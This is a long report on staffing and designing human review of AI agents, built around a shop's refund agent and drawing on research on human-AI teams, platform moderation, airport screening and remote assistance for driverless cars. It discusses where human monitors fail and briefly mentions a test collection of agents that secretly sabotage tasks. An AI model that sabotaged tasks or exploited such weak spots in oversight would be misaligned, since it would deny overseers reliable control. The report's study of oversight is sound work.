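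But a novice can't verify everything. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI-written criticisms of research papers. One scientist accepted several criticisms of the same paper while admitting they were "not an expert in this analysis procedure". If a scientist accepts AI criticisms outside their expertise, a novice refund reviewer probably will too.

The assistant may also make the same errors as the agent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. An assistant built on the same model as the refund agent might misread the customer's message in the same way and confirm the refund for the wrong kettle. A model from another developer might help, but the employer would have to test how often the two models make the same mistakes.

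People can also mistake shared evidence for independent support. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) show mathematically in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* that a person who counts the same evidence twice can become less accurate as the AI becomes more capable. If the reviewer and the assistant both rely on the agent's summary, their agreement adds no evidence that the summary is accurate. Giving the assistant the original records instead of the summary would make its errors less dependent on the agent's.

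Using the same AI assistant can also make reviewers' judgments more alike. In a very small study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI-written critique of a paper and scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. Its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have anchored all four to the same view, so their agreement isn't necessarily reassuring. If the shop pays for two reviewers, at least one should decide before seeing any advice from AI.

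### Sending people the right cases

Ideally, each case would go to whoever is more likely to get it right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested how close a simple rule comes to that. They gave 1,886 questions from nine collections to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and to more than 420 non-experts. The questions covered general and specialist knowledge, long texts and detecting deception.

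On the 952 questions in the main test, the AI was right in 68.9% of cases and the people's majority answer was right in 49.9%. The researchers then gave people the final say when the AI's confidence was low, using thresholds chosen on a separate set of questions. The best version was right in 69.3% of cases, a gain of about four questions, which could be chance.

People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The AI's confidence also did little to identify those questions. On the deception questions, it was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Gor and colleagues similarly found that when their quiz players and the AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence was almost useless for deciding who was right.

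Xu and colleagues also tried to help people with the questions the AI was least confident about. Showing them the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly and 5.3 points, which could have been due to chance, on those it had answered incorrectly. Participants tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

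Splitting the questions into smaller tasks helped with some long texts and factual searches but failed on all the deception questions. In one kind of case, the AI split a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening and never asked anyone whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. The same could happen if an assistant split the review of a refund into "Was the kettle damaged?" and "Was it delivered within 30 days?" Both answers would be yes, but nobody would check which kettle the agent had refunded.

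Xu and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is sending people the right cases and helping them catch the AI's mistakes, more than people's accuracy itself. In one collection, which tests whether agents secretly sabotage a task, people noticed patterns familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI was better at finding sabotage hidden in routine operations. This suggests sorting cases by type as well as by the AI's confidence. For example, a sudden change of e-mail address and payment card could go to a person even if the AI is sure the case is sound.

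### Escalating to an expert

Telling novices to "escalate when unsure" is not enough, because reviewers can be confident even when they miss a fault, as Dissanayake and colleagues' participants were. Some cases should therefore go to an expert automatically. The following rules for the refund agent are an example.

| The novice decides alone | The case goes to an expert |
|---|---|
| The records and a written rule settle the question | No rule covers the case, or two rules conflict |
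| The agent refunded the wrong item for a small amount | The same mistake appears in several cases |
| The customer confirmed a new address from the old e-mail account | A new e-mail address and a new card appear shortly before a refund |
| The reviewer can explain every step | The reviewer can't explain a step, or two reviewers disagree |

For other cases, the employer can set a threshold by comparing costs. If p is the chance that a case contains a fault, r is the share of such faults that the expert catches, L is the loss from a missed fault and C is the cost of the expert's time, escalation is worthwhile when

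p × r × L > C

Suppose the expert's time costs €5 a case and the expert catches 80% of the faults. The shop loses €40 when the agent refunds the wrong kettle, so a refund case should go to the expert if the chance of a fault exceeds about 16%. If a thief could take €2,000, the case should go to the expert if the chance exceeds about 0.3%. A single confidence threshold for both would send the expert too many refund cases or too few possible thefts.

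An employer can treat a reviewer's "80% sure" as a probability only after comparing such statements with known cases. In Carro and colleagues' results, judges were right 61.3% of the time overall, 74.0% when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100, and 75.0% when it was at least 85. Only 27.6% of the judgments met the stricter cut-off, so sending the rest to an expert would have escalated almost three-quarters of the cases, and a quarter of the remaining answers would still have been wrong. The employer should do this calculation on cases with about the same share of faults as ordinary work.

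The escalation threshold also depends on how many cases the experts can handle. If the shop's agent handles 10,000 cases a day and 5.6% are escalated, as in the mammography study, the experts receive 560 cases a day. If they can handle only 200, the shop should send the cases with the highest expected loss and record how many others it would have sent.

Experts also miss faults. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They changed their own ratings in 21% of the cases with planted errors and 17% of the others, so they often noticed a problem without acting on it. If the shop's experts caught only 44% of faults, the threshold for the wrong kettle would rise from 16% to 28%. An escalation form should require the expert to make a decision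 and name the line that supports it.

Each of the expert's decisions can help train the novices. If the expert finds a fault, the shop can use disguised versions of the case in practice sessions and as planted faults. A case that only looked suspicious can serve as a sound example. If several reviewers escalate the same question, the written rules probably need a new sentence. The expert's explanation should go to everyone who does the job, not just the person who asked.

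Escalated cases can't be the only training material, because they include only problems that someone noticed or a rule caught. The random sample of approved cases that experts read can supply problems that were missed. If most escalated cases are sound, reviewers may stop escalating, so the shop should tell them that a justified question is good work even when the expert approves the case.

### When a novice adds nothing

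Having a novice repeat checks that software does reliably, such as adding up earlier refunds, adds expense but no benefit. To find out whether a novice helps with harder judgments, a test should measure what share of the faults missed by the software the novice catches. This share may be much lower than the novice's overall catch rate.

Suppose 100,000 cases contain 100 faults and an automated check catches 90. A novice who catches 60% of faults overall might catch only two of the remaining ten, because those are the hardest to spot. The novice would need more than 3,300 hours to read all the cases at two minutes each, or over 1,600 hours for each additional fault. The employer would do better to have experts read a small sample and improve the check.

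A novice can even reduce the catch rate. If the check flags 90% of faults, but its flags take effect only when a novice confirms them, and the novice confirms 80% of the correct ones, the system catches only 72% of faults. Such a veto still makes sense if false alarms do serious harm, but the employer should count the faults that the veto lets through.

Research on teams of people and AI suggests that this problem is common. Recchia and colleagues describe a review of 106 experiments in which the teams did worse on average than the better of the person and the AI. Teams tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. Kong and colleagues analysed data on 643 workers and found that help from AI raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but that the stronger of the two models would have done better alone. The workers gave its answers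 only about a quarter of the weight they deserved.

Guo and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, once the errors of a person and an AI are similar beyond a certain point, no way of combining their answers and confidence beats the better of the two. Their proof does not cover discussions that produce new answers. Gor and colleagues' quiz teams, for example, found the right answer in 5.5% of cases where neither the players nor the AI had it at first. Those players were experts, and the organisers had chosen questions that suited the different strengths of people and AI.

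A novice who reviews refunds is most likely to catch faults that the automated check misses when they have information it lacks, such as what a customer said on the phone or how a local fraud usually works. The shop can measure this by planting such faults and counting how many the novice catches. If the novice catches almost none, the shop shouldn't rely on them as a second safeguard, though the law may still require a person to oversee a high-risk system.

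## Running a large workforce with high turnover

It is easier to train reviewers in person and notice when one starts to skim with a staff of ten than with hundreds. A company with hundreds also has to replace people constantly, apply the same rules on every shift, and avoid rewarding speed over care. Social media platforms, US airports and operators of driverless cars already manage workforces like this. They publish a fair amount about hiring, training and pay, but very little about what share of faults their staff catch.

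### What platforms publish about moderation

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish data on content moderation at least once a year, or twice a year for the largest. The first reports in a common format were due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). Platforms must state how many moderators they employ, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. Maynard, who compiled the platforms' tables, adds that the tables list internal and external moderators separately and break the numbers down by language.

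Such counts can show, for example, that a platform has millions of users in a country but hardly any moderators who read the language spoken there. They don't show how many posts each moderator has to judge in an hour, or how many of those judgments are right. The reports include accuracy figures, but the European Commission describes these as the accuracy and error rate of automated systems, so a platform can publish a report without stating what share of violations its human moderators catch.

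The best-known error figure comes from appeals. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users challenged through the platforms' own complaints systems. The figure covers only appealed decisions, so it isn't moderators' overall error rate. If a platform removes a million posts, users appeal 20,000 of the removals, and the platform restores 6,000, it has reversed 30% of the appealed decisions but only 0.6% of all removals. The true share of wrong removals could be much higher than 0.6%, because many people don't bother to appeal.

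Appeals also reveal mostly false alarms, because people complain when a platform deletes their post, but a harmful post that stays up may draw no complaint. Similarly, a customer whom the refund agent wrongly refuses will write in, but one who receives €85 for a €45 kettle probably won't. Software makes some of the platforms' decisions, so a reversal may correct a program's mistake rather than a person's.

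eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that independent bodies that settle disputes outside court overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of the disputes they resolved. The figure suggests that internal appeals leave many mistakes uncorrected, but it isn't an overall error rate, because the bodies reviewed only about 1,800 cases involving major platforms, brought by users who cared enough to pursue them.

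The law also requires outside audits of the largest platforms. The consultancy KPMG compared the audit reports and found that auditors gave the most negative opinions on content moderation duties, especially complaint handling. These audits check whether a platform meets its legal duties. To measure how accurate the moderators are, an auditor would have to give experts random samples of both the posts moderators removed and the posts they left up, and have the experts judge them without seeing the original decisions. To measure the accuracy of agent reviewers, an employer likewise needs samples of both the actions they blocked and the actions they approved.

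### Protecting moderators and protecting accuracy

Moderators may spend hours a day looking at violence and abuse, and some suffer psychological harm. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which the Communications Workers of America union published with TechEquity, refers to African moderators who make social media safer "at great personal cost". Only 23% of the 160 US data workers surveyed had health insurance from their employer, and the survey describes their access to mental health benefits as limited or non-existent.

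Employers can rotate moderators to other work, schedule extra breaks, or blur images until the moderator chooses to look. A measure that makes the job more bearable may leave accuracy unchanged or even reduce it, so employers need to measure the two effects separately. In Buser and colleagues' laboratory experiment, for example, screeners who had breaks reported less distress but detected threats no better.

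The table sets out what each measure might do. Apart from the screeners' result, its entries are reasoning and not experimental findings.

| Measure | Likely effect on health | Likely effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks | Less distress, as among the screeners | Little change within an hour, possibly more in long sessions |
| Rotation to other work | Less time with disturbing material | Some relief from monotony, but a second set of rules to learn |
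| Blurred or grey images | A weaker shock | Missed details if the moderator decides without revealing the image |
| Counselling | Support after a bad day | No direct effect, though experienced people may stay longer |

Most reviewers of refund logs will never see a violent image, but customers send threats and abuse to support departments, and an agent that moderates posts will pass the worst ones to its reviewers. An employer could record distress and sick leave among reviewers who see such material, alongside their catch rates and false alarms. If blurring images reduces distress but the catch rate falls, the employer may still be able to show each image blurred at first and require the reviewer to reveal it before approving it.

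### Turnover among US airport screeners

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport screening in the United States, employs almost 50,000 screening officers at nearly 440 airports. GAO's *Transportation Security Administration Could Further Improve Officer Engagement* (2024), a report by congressional auditors, gives an attrition rate of about 17% for 2022. This rate is the number who left for any reason during the year, divided by the average number employed.

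In July 2023 the TSA raised officers' pay by an average of 22%, or almost $11,000 a year. Attrition was about 12% in 2023, based on figures through August. Kelley (2026), testifying for the officers' union, put it at 8.6% in 2024, after the pay rise and a new union contract. By April 2026 officers had gone through three government shutdowns in just over six months, with delayed pay, and the acting head of the TSA told Congress that attrition was nearing 25%, according to the *Hearing Report* by AAAE, an association of airport executives.

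| Period | Attrition | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 17% | Before the pay rise |
| 2023, to August | About 12% | Pay rise in July |
| 2024 | 8.6% | New union contract in May |
| April 2026 | Nearly 25% | Three shutdowns with delayed pay |

The pattern strongly suggests that pay matters, and TSA officials credit the pay rise with reducing departures. But every officer got the rise at about the same time, so there was no comparison group. The contract and the wider job market may also have contributed.

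The figures also don't fully agree. During the shutdown of October and November 2025, about 1,110 officers left in 43 days, 25% more than in the same period of 2024, according to AAAE's account of an earlier hearing. That implies about 890 departures in those weeks of 2024, or roughly 15% a year in a workforce of 50,000, well above the union's 8.6%. The season may explain the difference, or the two figures may cover different kinds of departures. An employer comparing its turnover with another company's should first check that both define it the same way.

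Pay may have less effect on how people feel about the work itself. GAO analysed survey answers from 14,223 officers to find what was associated with engagement, meaning a sense of purpose in the job. Satisfaction with pay had no significant link to engagement once GAO accounted for other answers. Officers who said their supervisor gave constructive suggestions scored 10.6 points higher on the 100-point engagement scale, the largest difference for any question. This is partly because the scale includes several questions about supervisors. Only a third of officers replied, and engagement does not measure how good they are at detection. Still, useful feedback takes few resources to provide, and reviewers of agents seldom receive any.

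The TSA had made such feedback less likely. In 2019 it dropped a requirement that supervisors record 12 instances of coaching per quarter, and in 2020 it replaced a four-point performance rating with pass or fail. In the 2022 financial year, only four of 35,204 officers failed, so managers could not use the rating to decide whom to retrain.

High turnover is hard to manage partly because replacing staff takes so long. The TSA needs four to six months to hire and train a replacement, according to AAAE. It lengthened its basic course from two weeks to three in January 2023 to add more practice in reading X-rays, and officers typically train for six months before they start the job, as Government Executive's *After two days of training, TSA says ICE personnel are ready* (2026) reports. In March 2026, when airports were badly short of staff, immigration officers with two days of training filled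 in by checking travellers' identification and managing crowds. An employer short of reviewers could similarly have temporary staff answer customers so that trained reviewers can keep reading logs.

### What covert tests can and can't show

The inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security sends people through airports with hidden objects to test the screening. Tests like these are the best available check on a workforce's real catch rate, but the government classifies the results.

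| Report | What inspectors tested | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Body scanners and the officers who use them | "Disappointing and troubling" results, with no official rate |
| 2017 | Checkpoint equipment and officers | Weaknesses in officers, equipment and procedures |
| 2022 | Screening of checked baggage | Weaknesses in officers, equipment and procedures |
| 2025 | Checkpoints, with simulated weapons and explosives | Serious weaknesses, with no official rate |

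The public versions of the reports are brief. DHS OIG (2015) gives the purpose of the first test but withholds the number of attempts. The Washington Times (2015) reported that the tests took place at eight airports and that the inspector general blamed technology, human error and the TSA's procedures. DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA’s Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) made eight recommendations, and DHS OIG (2022) made three.

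The only failure rate for 2017 was leaked by an anonymous source quoted in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017). The source said that officers, their equipment or their procedures had failed more than half the time, and answered "You are in the ballpark" when asked whether the rate was 80%.

That answer is far too vague to use as a measurement. Nobody outside the government knows how many attempts there were or how hard the objects were to find. The rate also combines three causes. If a scanner doesn't mark a hidden object, the officer has nothing to respond to, and training the officer wouldn't help. Training also wouldn't help a reviewer whose display leaves out the customer's message. A covert test of an agent's reviewers should therefore record whether the evidence was on the screen, whether the reviewer opened it, and what they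 decided.

People outside the government also can't tell whether turnover makes officers miss more. Inspectors found weaknesses in 2017, in 2022, when attrition was about 17%, and in 2025, soon after attrition had apparently fallen by half. Without the detection rates, outsiders can't tell whether detection got better or worse between those inspections.

Test results are useful only if they reach the people who can act on them. In 2019 GAO found that the TSA had set no timetable for fixing the weaknesses that covert tests revealed. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, the department classified a key finding of the 2025 report, issued on 1 November, as top secret and allowed only 13 people to see it, none of them in the TSA's leadership. In March 2026 the inspector general was still waiting to hear whether the agency agreed with the recommendations. A company would waste its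 tests in the same way if it hid reviewers' results from their trainers, perhaps for fear of lawsuits.

### Remote assistants for driverless cars

Helping driverless cars remotely is perhaps the closest existing job to supporting many AI agents at once. When a car meets something it can't interpret, such as an unusual road closure, it can send a request to a remote assistant, who looks through its cameras and answers a question or suggests a path. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they run this work. The Senate published their replies, which are the companies' own statements. They include *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), from a company that makes driverless trucks.

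Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). About half work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours a week, so Waymo needs almost 300 people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for breaks or absence.

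The ratio of cars to assistants doesn't show how busy the assistants are, because they answer requests rather than watch the cars continuously. Waymo provides about 400,000 rides a week, or 34 an hour for each assistant on duty. If one ride in ten led to a request, each assistant would handle between three and four an hour. If every ride did, they would have less than two minutes for each request. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, criticizes all seven companies for refusing to say how often their assistants step in, so outsiders can't tell which of these workloads is closer to the real one.

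The letters say more about training and shifts.

| Company | Training before live work | Working time | Checks on the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Coursework, shadowing, assisted practice, skill tests | 12-hour shifts, three or four days a week | Performance measures and recorded sessions |
| May Mobility | Course lasting several days, simulations, certification, supervised driving support | 6 hours 55 minutes of active work, with a 10-minute break every 75 minutes | Live observation and review of logged sessions |
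| Motional | About 60 days of classes, practice and supervised work | Not stated | Success rate and time per request |
| Tesla | Classes, time behind the wheel, simulated cases | About 7.5 hours of active work, two 15-minute breaks and lunch | Random audits, with coaching before a return to work |
| Waymo | Classes, simulations and a test for each type of request | Nine-hour shifts | Sampled cases, monthly coaching, recertification every six months |

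Shift lengths vary widely among people who do similar work. Aurora's 12-hour shifts, including breaks, are much longer than May Mobility's and three times as long as the four-hour sessions in which Ghylin and colleagues tested baggage screeners. None of the companies published results showing whether its schedule works better than another's, and a quiet 12-hour shift may be easier than a busy seven-hour one.

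Two practices would transfer well to overseeing the refund agent. According to Waymo's letter, its software gives assistants access only to the tools they are certified to use, and they can't change those permissions. The shop's system could likewise withhold account-change cases from a reviewer who has passed only the refund test. May Mobility turns badly handled requests into simulations that other assistants can practise on.

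Assistants' training also has to change as the cars do. In 2022, about 90% of requests to Motional's assistants concerned unusual stationary obstacles. The share is now about 6%, because the cars have become better at driving round them. These figures are shares, so they don't show how far the total number of requests has fallen. A course designed in 2022 would have spent most of its time on a problem assistants now rarely see. A course built around an AI agent's early mistakes could go out of date in the same way.

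Remote assistance is a limited model for oversight because assistants help only when the car requests it, so they can't correct a mistake the car doesn't detect. The Uber test car in Tempe never identified the pedestrian, so nothing would have triggered a request for help. Likewise, an agent that consults a person only when it is unsure would never ask about the wrong kettle. The shop still needs reviewers to check cases in which the agent reported no problem.

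Assistants can also give wrong information. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that US crash investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. Every company assured Markey that its cars would reject dangerous advice. His office asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection played a part, but offers no evidence for either. Whatever the cause, the car and the assistant did not correct each other. Employers who expect agents and reviewers to notice each other's mistakes need to test both with planted faults.

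### Speed targets and unpaid time

Contractors who label data and grade AI models' answers often have less training than remote assistants and more pressure to work fast. In a survey by the Communications Workers of America, 87% of workers said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. More than half of those given an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Workers also complained about unpaid training.

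Two-thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week at the computer waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid when no tasks were available. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week.

A union that campaigns on these issues published the survey, and its 160 respondents may not be typical of US data workers. The survey also asked workers about their accuracy but didn't test it. Still, workers are in a good position to know whether they had time to read the instructions, and their complaint fits the finding that airport screeners miss more when they handle many images a minute.

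An employer can easily create this pressure by paying per case. Suppose the shop pays 50 cents for each refund case. A reviewer who takes three minutes per case earns €10 an hour, and one who takes 90 seconds earns €20. If one case in 1,000 contains a natural fault, a reviewer who handles 100 cases a day meets one about every two working weeks. They see the extra money every day, but usually neither they nor their employer finds out about the faults they miss.

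Hourly pay removes the direct reward for skimming, but a daily target can bring it back. A fairer target would be based on log length. A 500-word log takes about two minutes to read, so a target of 40 cases an hour leaves too little time to read the whole log, let alone open the customer's order. The shop could also stop counting cases above a certain number per hour, so that nobody gains by going faster. Waymo measures both correctness and handling time, which is better than measuring time alone, but staff will soon learn which of the two their supervisor cares about.

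Training also needs paid time. Twenty minutes of practice a week for 64 reviewers comes to about 21 hours. If they spend a combined 1,400 hours a week reviewing, practice adds 1.5% to their hours. If the employer doesn't pay for that time, reviewers have reason to rush through the practice, and those who need the money most will have the least time for it.

### When the rules change faster than the training

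Large workforces are slow to learn about new rules. Representatives of US airport officers told GAO that many officers had no time at work to read their e-mail, so they missed news of policy changes. At three of the five airports GAO visited, officers said they lacked the time or the computers to complete their training, and at two they said that pre-shift briefings didn't contain useful or current information. The five airports weren't a representative sample, but any employer whose staff spend the whole shift working through a queue can expect similar problems.

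Suppose the shop shortens its refund limit for damaged goods from 30 days to 21, starting on Monday. Its reviewers check 4,000 refunds a day, and 3% of them are for goods delivered between 22 and 30 days ago. If a quarter of the reviewers haven't heard about the new limit, they will approve about 30 refunds a day that their colleagues would reject. The records will show reviewers disagreeing, and a manager may think some of them are careless when the shop failed to tell them about the change.

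Reviewers need practice with a new rule as well as an e-mail announcing it. Zoox, another driverless taxi company, gives its assistants extra training whenever their tools change or the cars start serving a new area. The shop could show each reviewer three short cases before their first shift under the new rule, such as deliveries 20, 21 and 22 days ago, and hold back real refunds until they get all three right. It also has to update its planted cases on the day the rule changes. Approving a refund on day 25 used to be correct and is now an error, so an old answer key would penalise the reviewers who had learned the change.

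Standards can also drift even when the rules stay the same. New reviewers ask the person at the next desk, and each team gradually settles on its own idea of what counts as suspicious. To detect this, the shop could give all its reviewers the same 20 cases once a month and compare their answers with an answer key written by experts. If 40 of 64 reviewers get one case wrong, the rule is probably unclear and needs rewriting. If one reviewer gets six cases wrong that nearly everyone else gets right, that person needs coaching. If most of one team makes the same mistake, the supervisor may be teaching it.

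The shop needs the experts' answer key because the standards of a whole team can shift in the same direction. If all the reviewers have grown used to approving small overpayments, comparing their decisions with each other won't reveal the mistake.

### How many reviewers a company needs

The number of reviewers depends on the volume of work, the share that people review, the time per case and how much of each day they can spend reviewing:

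staff = (actions per day × share reviewed × minutes per case) ÷ (60 × reviewing hours per person) × cover

Suppose a company's agents take 200,000 actions a day and people review 2% of them, at three minutes each. That makes 4,000 cases and 200 hours of reviewing a day. If each person can review for five hours a day and spends the rest of the shift on breaks, practice and meetings, the company needs 40 people at work every day. Multiplying by 1.6 to cover weekends, holidays and sickness gives 64 staff. If 40% leave each year, the company has to train about 26 replacements.

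All of these numbers are invented, but they make it possible to see what each choice costs.

| Choice | Reviewing hours a day | People at work each day | Total staff | Replacements a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% reviewed, 3 minutes each | 200 | 40 | 64 | 26 |
| Slower pace, 4.5 minutes each | 300 | 60 | 96 | 38 |
| Two reviewers for every case | 400 | 80 | 128 | 51 |
| Two reviewers at the slower pace | 600 | 120 | 192 | 77 |
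| 4% reviewed, 3 minutes each | 400 | 80 | 128 | 51 |

Experts also have to check the flags. If reviewers wrongly flag 5% of sound cases, they produce about 200 false alarms a day. Checking these at five minutes each takes almost 17 hours, which is more than three experts' daily reviewing time.

Having a second reviewer check the same actions takes as much reviewer time as reviewing twice as many actions once, but it may catch far fewer faults. Suppose one action in 1,000 is faulty and the agents commit 200 faults a day. A random 2% of actions then contains four faults on average, and a reviewer who catches 80% finds 3.2 of them. If a second reviewer checks the same actions and the two tend to miss the same faults (a correlation of 0.5), the catch rate rises to about 88% and the pair finds 3.5. If the second reviewer instead checks another 2% of actions, the pair finds 6.4.

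Double review can be a better use of staff than wider single review if the company picks risky cases instead of random ones. A second review of the riskiest 2% of cases catches another 8% of the faults in that group, while a first review of the next 2% catches 80% of the faults there. Double review is therefore better only when the next group contains less than a tenth as many faults as the first, or when its faults do much less harm. For example, a company might reasonably have two people check changes of payment details and one person check a wider range of small refunds.

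Turnover adds training costs. Training 26 recruits a year for three weeks each takes 78 weeks of paid time, equivalent to one and a half full-time jobs. If training took 60 days, as at Motional, it would take up more than four full-time jobs. If only 80% of trainees pass the competence test, the company has to start training 33 people to gain 26. If it kept as few as the QA-SRL annotation project, which retained 11 of 30, it would have to start with 71.

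The delay in replacing reviewers can hurt more than the cost. If the company starts looking for a replacement only when someone leaves, and hiring and training take five months, about 11 of its 64 posts will be empty at any time. The remaining reviewers would then each have to handle about a fifth more cases, or leave the extra ones unread. Hiring in advance avoids this, as long as the company can predict how many people will leave.

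High turnover also means many reviewers are new. If people leave at a steady rate of 40% a year, about 18% of the staff have been there for less than six months, compared with 5% at a turnover of 10%. Suppose newcomers catch 60% of faults and everyone else catches 80%. The team then catches about 76% of faults at 40% turnover and 79% at 10%. This loss is fairly small, and it could be smaller still, since airport screeners did not get better merely by staying in the job. Higher pay may well be worth it because it saves on hiring and keeps posts filled, but a company that wants a much higher catch rate will also have to give its reviewers better practice and more time for each case.
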